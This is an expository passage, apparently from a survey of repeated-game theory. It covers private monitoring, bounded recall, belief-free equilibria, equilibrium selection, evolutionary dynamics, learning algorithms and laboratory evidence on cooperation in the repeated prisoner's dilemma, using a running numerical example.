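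Hörner and Olszewski's assumptions differ from Cole and Kocherlakota's in two main ways. They allow the players to behave differently, and they require much richer signals. In the dilemma, there must be at least four possible signals, and no outcome (CC, CD, DC or DD) may have signal probabilities that a weighted combination of the others could reproduce. They also assume public draws. They conclude that the negative example depends on the symmetry restriction, the poor signals or both. The published version, *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2009), calls the negative result "an artefact of a further restriction".

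Symmetry matters in the running example. When d is between 50 and 90 for both players, CD and DC are both equilibria of the round, so the oldest signal could determine who cooperates. The argument that play cannot depend on past signals then no longer works.

The memory in Hörner and Olszewski's construction grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so their theorem does not give a designer one memory length that works for all patient players. They do not know whether a fixed length would be enough.

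### Private signals and the start of a punishment

Suppose instead that each player privately sees the other's move, with an independent 1% chance of misreading it. Both use grim trigger, and δ is 0.9. In the first round, player 1 sees a defection.

Player 1 knows that player 2 intended to cooperate, so the reading must be wrong. There is also a 99% chance that player 2 saw player 1 cooperate and will cooperate again. Player 1 can expect to average about 70 points by continuing to cooperate and about 39 by starting the punishment, so player 1 will ignore the reading. But if both players ignore apparent defections in the first round, either can defect in that round without being punished.

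After a bad public signal, the players know that neither was supposed to defect, but they still punish because each expects the other to do so. Both see the same signal, so they can use it to start the punishment together, which they could not do with independent private signals.

### Why a short memory can help

Some private signals are almost public, as when two firms read the same market report and occasionally misread a figure. A firm that sees a bad signal is then nearly certain that the other saw it too. This is enough to start a punishment, but each firm may later become unsure what the other will do.

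Suppose each player privately reads the two-valued signal described earlier, which is good after 10% of rounds of mutual defection. If one player reads it as bad, there is a 0.1% chance that the other reads it as good. Each player's strategy is to cooperate until reading a bad signal, then defect forever. Player 1 reads one bad signal and then eight good ones. While player 1 is defecting, a good signal is four times as likely if player 2 is still cooperating, so each good signal quadruples the odds that player 2 missed the bad one. After eight good signals, these odds have risen from about 1 in 1,000 to about 65 to 1. Player 1 would then rather go back to cooperating, contrary to the strategy.

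Limiting memory prevents an old disagreement from having a permanent effect. If play depends only on the last ten signals and the two players have a 0.1% chance of reading each one differently, their records match about 99% of the time. Mailath and Morris (2006) proved in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* that any strict public equilibrium with bounded recall remains an equilibrium when the signals become slightly private. An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by departing from it, so a small doubt about the other's record does not change the best choice.

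Cooperating after a good signal and defecting after a bad one is a strict equilibrium at a δ of 0.95 if a good signal follows 30% of rounds of mutual defection. A defector gains 45 points but expects to lose about 49.7. The rule can therefore withstand a small chance that the players read the latest signal differently. If good signals follow only 10% of such rounds, permanent defection is the only equilibrium in symmetric public strategies with bounded recall.

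Mailath and Morris also proved a partial converse. Strict equilibria with finitely many states generally fail if old signals can affect play indefinitely and the private signals are varied enough to create misleading histories like player 1's. Although a short memory is usually a disadvantage, here it keeps players from drawing the wrong conclusions from a long record.

Mailath and Olszewski wanted bounded recall partly for this reason. Under their announcement plans, such as the 21-round plan described earlier, deviating makes a player worse off by a margin that does not disappear as δ approaches 1. The plans therefore tolerate the same small amount of noise for all sufficiently patient players, provided the signals are nearly perfect and nearly public. Hörner and Olszewski's equilibria also extend to private signals that are almost public, and these signals can be much noisier. But these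 equilibria require players to be exactly indifferent between some messages, so the strategies must fit the details of the monitoring.

### Strategies that do not depend on beliefs

When private signals are independent, players cannot rely on having similar records. Piccione and, separately, Ely and Välimäki found another solution for the prisoner's dilemma. Each player makes the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every round, so neither needs to work out what the other has seen. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the other player's private history.

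Suppose each player in the running game misreads the other's move 5% of the time and δ is 0.9. Both use a machine with two states:

- In the cooperating state, the player cooperates, and switches to the defecting state with probability 13.3% after seeing a defection.
- In the defecting state, the player defects, and switches to the cooperating state with probability 4.4% after seeing cooperation.

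If player 1 is in the cooperating state, player 2 gains 45 points by defecting, but defecting also raises the chance that player 1 sees a defection from 5% to 95%. Each time player 1 sees a defection, player 2 loses 50 points in expected future payoffs. Defecting therefore lowers player 2's expected future payoffs by 0.9 × 50 = 45 points, which exactly offsets the gain.

If player 1 is in the defecting state, player 2 loses 15 points by cooperating. Cooperating raises the chance that player 1 sees cooperation by the same 90 percentage points, and player 2's expected future payoffs are 16.7 points higher when player 1 sees it. The expected gain is therefore about 15 points, which again equals the loss.

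Player 2 is indifferent in both states, so she does not need to know which one player 1 is in. Every strategy is a best reply, including following the same machine. Two players who both use the machine and start in the cooperating state average 72.5 points each. The machine can be adjusted to work for any δ above about 0.55, but more patience does not raise the average. The remaining loss of 2.5 points comes from the 5% error rate, and would fall to about 0.5 points with an error rate of 1%.

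*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) uses randomising finite automata to prove that patient players can achieve any feasible payoffs above minmax if their private signals are accurate enough, even if those signals are independent. Matsushima later extended the result to independent signals that are only slightly informative by adding a review phase, in which players judge each other on many rounds at once.

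The dilemma suits this method because a player who cooperates gives the other at least 75, whatever the other does, while a player who defects gives the other at most 30. Small expected penalties in one state and small expected rewards in the other can make the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting without closing this gap. Ely and colleagues found that belief-free equilibria support many payoffs in other two-player games, but usually not enough for a folk theorem, even when the noise disappears.

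Belief-free equilibria have a weakness: an indifferent player has no positive reason to choose the required probabilities. In the example, player 1 must switch states after 13.3% of observed defections, although switching after all or none would earn just as much. If small random changes in payoffs broke the ties, players might act on those changes instead of on what the other player did. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris showed in 2008 that Ely and Välimäki's equilibrium with one round of memory cannot be approximated by one-round-memory equilibria of the game with such payoff changes.

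### The general theorem and its limits

*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2022) proves that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games with private monitoring if each player has enough possible signals. The players do not need to exchange messages or observe public random draws. The signals can be far from accurate and far from public, so in principle private monitoring does not prevent patient players from cooperating.

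Communication between players can make the problem easier. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, lets players send public messages that don't directly affect payoffs and proves a folk theorem for payoffs above those of a one-shot equilibrium. The theorem requires only that signals distinguish between each player's actions.

*An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games* (Pęski, 2012) reaches a very different conclusion by limiting how much information players can process. Players can have infinitely many private signals, but in each round they can sort their past into only finitely many categories. Their payoffs also change slightly at random from round to round. Under a further condition on the signals, players in every equilibrium play a one-shot equilibrium in each round, regardless of the past. In the running game,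 if the payoff changes are small enough, the players therefore always defect at every δ.

The further condition, connectedness, means that however a player's signals are divided into two groups, some signals in different groups lead to almost the same beliefs about what the other player saw. Suppose a player cooperates after signals in one group and defects after signals in the other. The signals that lead to similar beliefs give the player almost the same reasons to cooperate, and random payoff changes break any exact ties. The player therefore has no reason to behave differently after the two groups of signals, so the division has no effect on play.

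Bounded recall alone does not cause this failure. Public signals are not connected, because each player knows exactly what the others saw. Independent private signals are not connected either. Pęski shows that cooperation or other history-dependent play can return if any one of the three assumptions is dropped. A version of the theorem does apply to finitely many signals if they are close to connected, and it limits play more tightly when players sort the past into fewer categories.

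The timing of the payoff changes also matters. If players learn the next round's change at the same time as the current signal, they can process both together. If the signals are also rich enough, the players' next move may depend on the last round but not on anything earlier.

Sugaya's theorem is consistent with this result because the theorem allows more complicated strategies and does not include random payoff changes. Pęski noted that an earlier version of Sugaya's proof relied heavily on belief-free methods, so it was unclear whether the proof would still hold with such changes.

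Another limit appears when signals become less informative as players become more patient. Firms that adjust prices every day instead of every month give more weight to the next round, but one day's sales reveal less than a month's. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) bound the strength of players' incentives in terms of patience, signal precision and the variance of payoffs. The usual folk theorems hold signal quality fixed while δ approaches 1, so they do not cover cases where both change.

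Large groups face a similar difficulty at a fixed δ. If thousands of people contribute to a common fund, one person's defection hardly changes the total. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman model such signals using differential privacy, which requires that one player's action have very little effect on the probability of any signal. When that effect is small enough, every equilibrium stays close to one-shot equilibrium play in every round. In the running game, if a defection lowered the chance of a good signal only from 0.9 to 0.89, the punishment after a bad signal would have to take away 4,500 points to deter it. Since bad signals would occur 10% of the time even when everyone cooperated, honest players would lose an average of 450 points a round to protect a gain of 45.

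## Whether players will reach the cooperative equilibrium

When δ is at least 0.5, grim trigger and permanent defection are both equilibria of the running example, and the folk theorems do not determine which one the players will expect. Researchers have tried to answer this question by modeling the players' doubts about each other, a small chance that one of them follows a fixed rule, or the way strategies spread and change over time.

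### How much trust cooperation needs

Suppose a player believes that the other will use grim trigger with probability p and will otherwise always defect. The player is choosing between the same two strategies. Against grim trigger, using grim trigger earns 75 on average and always defecting earns 120 − 90δ, so cooperation is worth 90δ − 45 more. Against a permanent defector, grim trigger earns 15 in the first round and 30 afterwards, which lowers the average by 15(1 − δ). Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if

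p(90δ − 45) ≥ (1 − p) × 15(1 − δ).

In terms of the gain from defecting on a cooperator, g, and the loss from cooperating with a defector, ℓ, this becomes

p ≥ ℓ(1 − δ) / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

In the running game, g is 1 and ℓ is 1/3, so the right-hand side is (1 − δ)/(5δ − 2). The middle column of the table gives its value at several discount factors, and the last column gives the corresponding value for a player who would punish with two rounds of mutual defection instead of grim trigger.

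| δ | Belief needed for grim trigger | Belief needed for two rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.571 | 0.50 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

At a δ of 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player would try it only if certain that the other will cooperate. At 0.9, a 4% chance that the other will cooperate is enough, because the player risks losing 15 points once and could gain 45 points in almost every later round.

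The two-round rule requires more trust than grim trigger because a permanent defector can exploit it again after every punishment. Even when δ is close to 1, a player must believe there is at least a 25% chance that the other player will follow the rule too. Two-round penance has the same threshold as grim trigger, since the victim keeps defecting until the offender accepts the penance.

Harsanyi and Selten's concept of risk dominance turns this into a prediction. With two strategies and a symmetric game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better against an opponent who is equally likely to use either. Setting p to 1/2 gives a threshold of

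δ = (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ) = 4/7,

or about 0.57, compared with g/(1 + g) = 1/2 for equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, players can sustain cooperation if they expect it, but permanent defection is the safer choice.

The equilibrium threshold does not depend on S, the payoff from cooperating alone, because nobody cooperates alone when both players follow the plan. Spagnolo and Blonski, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, criticised standard models of collusion for ignoring this payoff. They found that for many combinations of payoffs and discount factors, permanent defection risk-dominates every cooperative equilibrium. If S were −30 instead of 15 in the running game, grim trigger would still be an equilibrium at any δ of at least 0.5, but the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.7. At a δ of 0.6, the probability a player must assign to the other playing grim trigger for cooperation to be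 worthwhile would rise from 40% to 73%.

The later version, *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015), measures how risky a cooperative equilibrium is by comparing it with permanent defection, the only equilibrium without that risk. This measure gives the same critical discount factor that Blonski and others had derived from a set of axioms.

Risk dominance assumes even odds by convention, and nothing in the game makes players start with that belief. The belief required for cooperation is more informative than the risk-dominance threshold because it differs between a δ of 0.6 and a δ of 0.9, although cooperation is risk-dominant at both. It fits laboratory behaviour reasonably well, since Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where cooperating is very robust to doubts about the other player.

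The calculation also ignores communication between the players. Promises are useless in a single round of the dilemma, but in a repeated game they can help players settle on one equilibrium. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a different critical discount factor for players who can talk before choosing their strategies, and finds it useful for predicting cooperation in experiments.

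### A small chance of tit-for-tat

When players know which round is the last, backward induction leaves only permanent defection. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how a slight doubt about one player can overturn this result. It offers such doubts as an explanation for experiments in which people cooperate despite knowing when the game will end.

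Suppose the running game lasts 100 rounds, without discounting, and player 2 believes there is a 1% chance that player 1 is a fixed type who always plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise, player 1 is ordinary and would defect in every round. Player 2 could cooperate for as long as player 1 does. Compared with defecting throughout, this loses 15 points if player 1 is ordinary and gains 4,410 if player 1 is the fixed type. Weighted by probability, the gain is about 44 points and the loss about 15, so player 2 should cooperate in the first round. The same is true of any game longer than 35 rounds.

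But then an ordinary player 1 should not defect. If player 1 cooperates in the first round, player 2 will conclude that player 1 is the tit-for-tat type and will keep cooperating until the last round. Player 1 can collect more than 7,400 points this way, compared with 3,090 from defecting throughout, so permanent defection is not an equilibrium.

The general proof must allow for player 2 knowing that player 1 might be pretending. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, explain that it works by contradiction. If an ordinary player 1 behaved very differently from tit-for-tat, player 2 could easily tell the two apart and would cooperate with the tit-for-tat type. The ordinary player 1 would then gain by imitating that type. So however small the chance of the tit-for-tat type, both players must come close to full cooperation if the game is long enough. This holds in every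 sequential equilibrium, a refinement of subgame perfection for games in which players are unsure about each other.

Aumann and Sorin's main reservation is that the approach both assumes tit-for-tat and concludes it. If player 2 suspected a different fixed type, the players might reach a different outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that, with a suitable choice of type, a long finite game can have an equilibrium with payoffs near any feasible payoffs above minmax. For example, a small chance that one player insists on the cycle that yields 35 and 105 could support that cycle. The approach explains how players can cooperate despite a known last round, but it selects cooperation only if they suspect the right type.

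### Tit-for-tat by elimination

Aumann and Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave, had already arrived at tit-for-tat in 1978 without giving it any special role. They studied an infinitely repeated dilemma in which each player remembers only the other's last move. A strategy then consists of a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, so there are eight strategies. They repeatedly removed weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative does at least as well against every remaining strategy and better against at least one. Only tit-for-tat with a cooperative first move was left.

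The same procedure works in the running game with long-run average payoffs. The first move does not affect the average payoff of a player who always cooperates or always defects afterwards. Tit-for-tat does better starting with cooperation, and its opposite, which defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection, does better starting with defection. Dropping the inferior versions leaves four strategies. The table shows the average payoff of the strategy in each row against the strategy in each column.

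| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Opposite of tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 75 | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| Always defect | 120 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Tit-for-tat | 75 | 30 | 75 | 60 |
| Opposite of tit-for-tat | 120 | 15 | 60 | 52.5 |

Tit-for-tat never does worse than unconditional cooperation, so unconditional cooperation is eliminated first. Without unconditional cooperators to exploit, the opposite of tit-for-tat does worse than tit-for-tat against every remaining strategy, so it is eliminated next. Tit-for-tat and permanent defection then earn the same against permanent defection, but against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat earns 75 and permanent defection earns only 30, so permanent defection is eliminated last.

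The last step depends on that tie, because if the players discounted the future at all, tit-for-tat's loss of 15 points in the first round against a permanent defector would count, and tit-for-tat would no longer weakly dominate permanent defection. Aumann and Sorin regarded the result as purely computational, with no apparent theoretical explanation, but it led them to think that short memories might be related to cooperation.

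### Forgetful types and common interests

Aumann and Sorin wanted a model in which cooperation is the only possible result, without assumptions that favour any cooperative strategy. They found one, but it requires two players with common interests who repeat the game many times, with little or no discounting, and don't randomise. Each must believe there is a small chance that the other is committed to a fixed strategy. These fixed strategies must all have bounded recall with the same upper limit, and must include every strategy that repeats a single action.

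Under these conditions, an equilibrium exists, and every equilibrium gives both players nearly their best payoffs.

One of their examples shows why. Two players each choose high, medium or low, and always receive the same payoff. They get 3 each if both choose high, 2 if both choose medium, 1 if one chooses high and the other medium, and 0 if either chooses low. If they are stuck at medium, player 1 could start choosing high in every round. An ordinary player 1 was supposed to choose medium, so player 2 concludes that player 1 is a fixed type and experiments to find out which one. Once player 2 discovers that player 1 always chooses high, the best reply is high, and both get 3 from then on. Player 1 gains by switching, so permanent medium is not an equilibrium.

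Player 2 can risk experimenting because a forgetful type will not punish an experiment for long. The loss is at most a fixed number of points, while the benefit grows with the length of the game.

Player 1 might also be a vindictive type, which begins by choosing high but switches permanently to low if the other player ever chooses high. When player 1 chooses high, player 2 cannot tell whether this is the vindictive type or the type that always chooses high. Player 2 earns 1 a round against either type by staying at medium. Switching to high earns player 2 3 a round against the type that always chooses high, but against the vindictive type it earns 3 once and nothing afterward. In a long game, player 2 will therefore stay at medium if the vindictive type is more than twice as likely as the other. Choosing high to encourage player 2 to do the same then lowers player 1's payoff from 2 to 1,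 so both players remain at medium.

The vindictive type needs only a small finite automaton, so limiting the complexity of the types does not exclude it. The usual definition of finite memory is also too broad, because it lets a type remember its own recent moves. Such a type can hold a grudge by repeating a hostile action, as the one-round version of grim trigger does when it defects because it defected in the previous round. Aumann and Sorin's types may remember only the other player's recent moves. With three or more players, two of them can hold a grudge against a third in a similar way.

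The ban on randomising is also restrictive. Suppose the players each get 1 if both choose the first of two options and 0 otherwise. If they may randomise, the equilibrium payoffs in the perturbed game can come close to any value between 0 and 1. An unexpected move no longer proves that a player is a fixed type, so it is a weaker signal.

The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because its players do not have common interests. Aumann and Sorin illustrate the problem with a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Each could pretend to be a stubborn type who insists on the outcome that player prefers. They cannot both succeed, so the game has no equilibrium without randomising. Aumann and Sorin conjecture, "with some trepidation", that this happens in every game where no outcome is at least as good for both players as all the others, which includes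 the prisoner's dilemma.

Anderlini and Sabourian (1997), in *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games*, extended this kind of result to any finite number of players. Their theorem assumes that the players have common interests, do not discount future payoffs and use computer programs as strategies. A player who wants to signal cooperation works through a list of uncooperative programs and, in each round, does something that the next program on the list would not do. After enough rounds, the others have ruled out nearly all the uncooperative programs that this player might be using. The players take turns to signal, and the proof works backwards from the last player. The result fails with infinitely many players because there is no last player. The theorem does not apply to the dilemma either, because it requires common interests.

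### Which strategies can resist invasion

Evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread through a large population, apply to the dilemma. A strategy's basin of attraction is the set of starting populations from which it takes over. A strategy with a larger basin can resist a larger invasion.

The best-known early work was Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, which tit-for-tat won. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributed the success of cooperation in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation to its limited set of strategies, which left no equilibrium of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations of the finite game, which did have that equilibrium, cooperation could flourish for long periods but eventually died out.

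With no known last round, permanent defection is much more vulnerable. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2020) starts with a population of permanent defectors and grim-trigger players. The calculation is the same as for the belief threshold, except that p is now the share of grim-trigger players. At a δ of 0.9 in the running game, defectors can resist an invasion only if grim-trigger players make up less than 4% of the population. This threshold falls to zero as δ approaches 1.

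Grim trigger has the same weakness once players occasionally make mistakes. A variant can behave exactly like grim trigger until a particular sequence of events sets off permanent defection, then cooperate once more and continue to cooperate if the other player does the same. Two players who use the variant recognise each other by this extra cooperative move, which biologists and economists call a secret handshake. From then on, the original strategy is permanent defection and the variant is grim trigger, so the 4% threshold applies again. The events may be extremely rare, but this does not affect the comparison because they are equally rare for both strategies. Dal Bó and Pujals use this argument to prove that no unforgiving strategy, meaning one that defects forever after some history, has what they call a uniformly large basin.

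A strategy has a uniformly large basin if invaders must exceed some fixed share of the population to displace it, whatever finite combination of strategies they use. The same share must work for all sufficiently patient players when mistakes are rare enough. Checking a condition on pairs of invaders is enough to establish this for every combination, because each strategy's growth depends on payoffs from meetings between two players.

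Among symmetric strategies, which respond in the same way whichever player caused an outcome, only those that return to full cooperation after every history can pass this test. Strategies that punish with enough rounds of mutual defection pass in every prisoner's dilemma. Win-stay lose-shift passes if 2R > T + P, the same condition that determines whether one round of punishment can deter a defector. The running game just misses this condition because both sides equal 150. Tit-for-tat and penance are not symmetric, and for such strategies Dal Bó and Pujals prove only a lower bound on payoffs. They do not know whether an inefficient asymmetric strategy could have a uniformly large basin.

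These results favour strategies that return to cooperation after a mistake. But they describe how well a strategy resists invasion when it is already common, and a population could still start with a mix of strategies that leads to defection. In a population where everyone else always defects, players who punish with two rounds of mutual defection must make up about 25% of the total before their share starts to grow, even when δ is close to 1.

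### Cycles of invasion and collapse

Cooperation is less secure when players never make mistakes. In a population of grim-trigger players, unconditional cooperators earn the same 75 points as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. When δ is 0.9, a permanent defector averages 39 points against grim trigger and 120 against an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population, defectors earn more than 75 points and begin to spread. If defectors take over, cooperation can return by the two-step route described earlier.

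García and van Veelen proved in 2016 that no equilibrium is robust to such indirect invasions if players are sufficiently patient. Dal Bó and Pujals reach a more favourable conclusion largely because their players make mistakes. An accidental defection breaks the tie between unconditional cooperators and grim-trigger players, since only the grim-trigger players retaliate. Boyd had pointed out in 1989 that strategies can replace each other freely if they differ only after events that never happen, but mistakes make every event possible.

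Which result is the better guide depends on how often mistakes reveal the difference between strategies. If mistakes are so rare that chance outweighs the small payoff differences they produce, unconditional cooperators can still accumulate. Neither result supports the idea that a population will settle permanently on cooperation.

### Starting again after a disagreement

Players who can leave after cheating and find a new partner avoid ordinary retaliation. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) study a population where players can do this. Each player follows a sequence of m moves and then repeats the last one forever. Two players continue as long as their moves match. When their moves differ, they both go back to the start of their sequences.

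Cooperating from the first round is not stable, because a player could collect 120 points in every round by restarting after each defection. Stable cooperation has to begin with a "hazing period" of mutual defection, which reduces the gain from restarting. In the running game, two rounds of defection are enough if the players are patient. Two players who defect twice and then cooperate average about 66.5 points at a δ of 0.9. This opening works like that of the password machines described earlier.

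With three-move sequences and a δ of 0.9, only DDD and DDC are stable in the running game. The population moves towards DDC if more than about 32% of the players using either sequence use DDC. About a third of all possible starting populations therefore move towards permanent defection.

Longer sequences reduce this share. Russell and colleagues compare permanent defection with the sequence that defects until its last move and then cooperates. As m grows, the share of these cooperators needed to start displacing defectors falls towards 4% at a δ of 0.9, which is also the share needed for grim trigger. If δ also approaches 1, the fraction of starting populations that lead to permanent defection shrinks to zero.

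The population may not find the best form of cooperation. With seven moves, payoffs like those in the running game and very patient players, there are 17 stable sequences. In simulations from 100,000 starting populations, sequences with long hazing periods had the largest basins. As m increased, fewer starting populations converged to the best sequence, in which players start cooperating as soon as they safely can. Players who cooperate early do badly when most others still defect in the opening rounds.

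Random interruptions also limit the result. Suppose a pair has to start again with probability ε even though their moves matched. In the running game, no cooperative sequence is stable if ε is 0.5 or more. At lower values, cooperation is possible, but Russell and colleagues can no longer show that the basin of permanent defection disappears, no matter how long the sequences are or how patient the players are. If ε is 0.1, for example, their upper bound on that basin stays at about 4% of starting populations.

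### Learning from experience

Players can also adjust their strategies as they gain experience. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) considers two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy. If they remember one round and do not randomise, they can settle on the same strategy only if it is the one-round version of grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift or permanent defection. Ueda proves that these remain resting points when the players can learn strategies with longer memories. Win-stay lose-shift is unavailable in the running game.

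Which equilibrium the players reach depends on their starting point. At a δ of 0.9, if player 2 starts with one-round grim trigger, player 1's best reply is the same strategy, and they keep cooperating. If player 2 starts with tit-for-tat, a strategy famous for promoting cooperation, player 1 learns to cooperate after every history because it has no reason to learn to retaliate. Player 2's best reply is then always to defect, and player 1 learns to defect too, so defection becomes permanent.

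Real learning programs change more gradually. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates how much each move will earn in the long run after each recent history. It usually chooses the move with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and adjusts the estimates according to the results. A gradient-learning program shifts its probabilities towards strategies that seem to earn more. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that both kinds of program can sustain almost any payoffs that the folk theorem allows, using finite recall and without being given the payoffs in advance.

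Their theorems apply to programs that begin close to the equilibrium. If a Q-learning program's initial estimates are close enough to the correct values and its adjustments are small enough, its preferred moves will, with high probability, match the equilibrium from the start and never change. Gradient learners that start nearby will, with high probability, converge to behaviour that matches the equilibrium in every situation that still arises, although their strategies for other situations may differ. The equilibrium must be strict, which excludes the belief-free equilibria used with private signals.

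Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that their results make algorithmic collusion "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning". The theorems support a narrower claim, that learning programs can keep colluding once they are close to doing so. Permanent defection is also a strict equilibrium, so programs that start near it will tend to stay there. How often programs with arbitrary starting estimates end up cooperating depends on the relative sizes of the basins of attraction, which Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave for future work.

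## What people do in laboratory repeated dilemmas

Whether players cooperate depends on what they expect of each other, and theory alone cannot determine what they will expect. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs and the discount factor, let players see each other's moves exactly, and have them play many repeated games, each with a new partner. The results show fairly clearly when people cooperate, but researchers still disagree about which strategies they use.

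### A random end instead of discounting

In these experiments, a computer continues the game after each round with known probability δ, so people who care only about expected earnings should behave as if they discounted later rounds.

This requires people to understand how likely the game is to continue. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that in one experiment, 71% of participants knew exactly how many rounds to expect when the chance of another round (δ) was 0.5, and 56% knew when it was 0.75. The average guesses were 1.96 and 3.81 rounds, close to the correct values of 2 and 4.

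Attitudes to risk could also affect how participants play. Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo tested this in 2013 by paying some participants for every round and others only for the last one. Round t is played with probability δᵗ⁻¹ and is the last with probability (1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹, so both schemes give the rounds the same relative weights in expected pay, and only people who like or dislike risk should respond to them differently. Participants behaved similarly under both schemes.

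Dal Bó and Fréchette find that when games end at random, cooperation does not drop towards the end of a session. This addresses another concern, that because nobody believes an experiment can last forever, cooperation might unravel as it does when players know the last round. They find no evidence of this.

### What people learn from earlier games

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers, with 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. One or both of them co-wrote the studies that supplied 73% of the participants, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

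The table shows their estimates of how often people cooperate in the first round when g (the gain from defecting on a cooperator) and ℓ (the loss from cooperating with a defector) are both 0.5.

| Experience | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners respond only weakly to the chance of another round. With practice, they learn to defect when the game is likely to be short and to cooperate when it is likely to be long. At δ = 0.5, the risk-dominance threshold for these payoffs, cooperation stays near 50%.

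This explains why early experiments found that δ had only a small effect on cooperation. Roth and Murnighan's participants played only one game at each δ, and their cooperation rose from 19% to 36% over the same range of δ. Later experimenters let people play many games under the same conditions and found a much larger effect.

People learn partly from their partners. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of 5, even though chance alone determined the length. Two groups playing under identical rules could therefore end up cooperating at different rates if one happened to have more cooperative partners or longer games at the start.

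### When cooperation is an equilibrium but people still defect

The next table gives average first-round cooperation in the pooled data. The two conditions in the lower rows overlap, because cooperation can be risk-dominant only if it is also an equilibrium.

| Cooperation is | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| An equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
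| Risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Experienced players cooperate only about half the time when they could sustain cooperation. If cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, they cooperate about as rarely as people do in a single round. These results contradict the assumption, which economists often make, that players will coordinate on the best equilibrium available.

Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In two of the treatments, δ was 0.875 and cooperation was risk-dominant. By the seventh game, 86% of participants in one treatment cooperated in the first round, but only about a third did in the other. The main difference was the loss from cooperating with a defector, which was more than ten times as large in the second treatment. When the loss is larger, participants must be more confident in their partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. They must see at least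 a 5% chance that the partner will use grim trigger in the first treatment, and at least a 35% chance in the second.

This belief threshold predicts cooperation well when cooperation is risk-dominant. By the fifteenth game, lowering the threshold by 10 percentage points raises first-round cooperation by about 11 points. When cooperation is not risk-dominant, the threshold has no clear effect on experienced players. Dal Bó and Fréchette caution that the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold might predict cooperation just as well. The two measures are too closely correlated in existing experiments to tell which is the better predictor.

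The threshold matters only if people have reasonable beliefs about their partners. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) found that participants generally predicted the other player's next move accurately. In games with a random end, participants were somewhat too pessimistic in the early rounds, which could discourage some people from trying to cooperate.

### The strategies people choose

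A player's moves reveal only part of their strategy. If two people cooperate in every round, researchers can't see what either would have done after a defection. They have therefore used two main methods to identify strategies. In elicitation, participants write down a complete plan, which a computer carries out for them. In estimation, the method used in the experiment with random errors, researchers calculate which mixture of candidate strategies best fits the observed moves.

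Dal Bó and Fréchette's elicitation experiment produced the following shares of the three most common strategies.

| δ | Gain from defecting, g | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 2.57 | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 2.57 | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 2.57 | 22% | 6% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 25% | 36% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 12% | 35% | 30% |

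When the gain from defecting is high, cooperation is an equilibrium at δ = 0.75 but becomes risk-dominant only above about δ = 0.82. Accordingly, the share of players who always defect changes little between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, then falls sharply at δ = 0.9.

Other experiments give similar estimates. Across 17 treatments, including the six in the table, these three strategies account for most participants in 15 and at least 70% in 11. Few people cooperate unconditionally, and almost nobody uses win-stay lose-shift, despite its success in evolutionary simulations.

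These strategies need very little memory. Tit-for-tat requires remembering only the last round, as does the one-round version of grim trigger, which is indistinguishable from the original in most games. Many people choose tit-for-tat even though it is not subgame perfect, so they don't seem to avoid threats that theorists consider empty.

### Do people decide at random?

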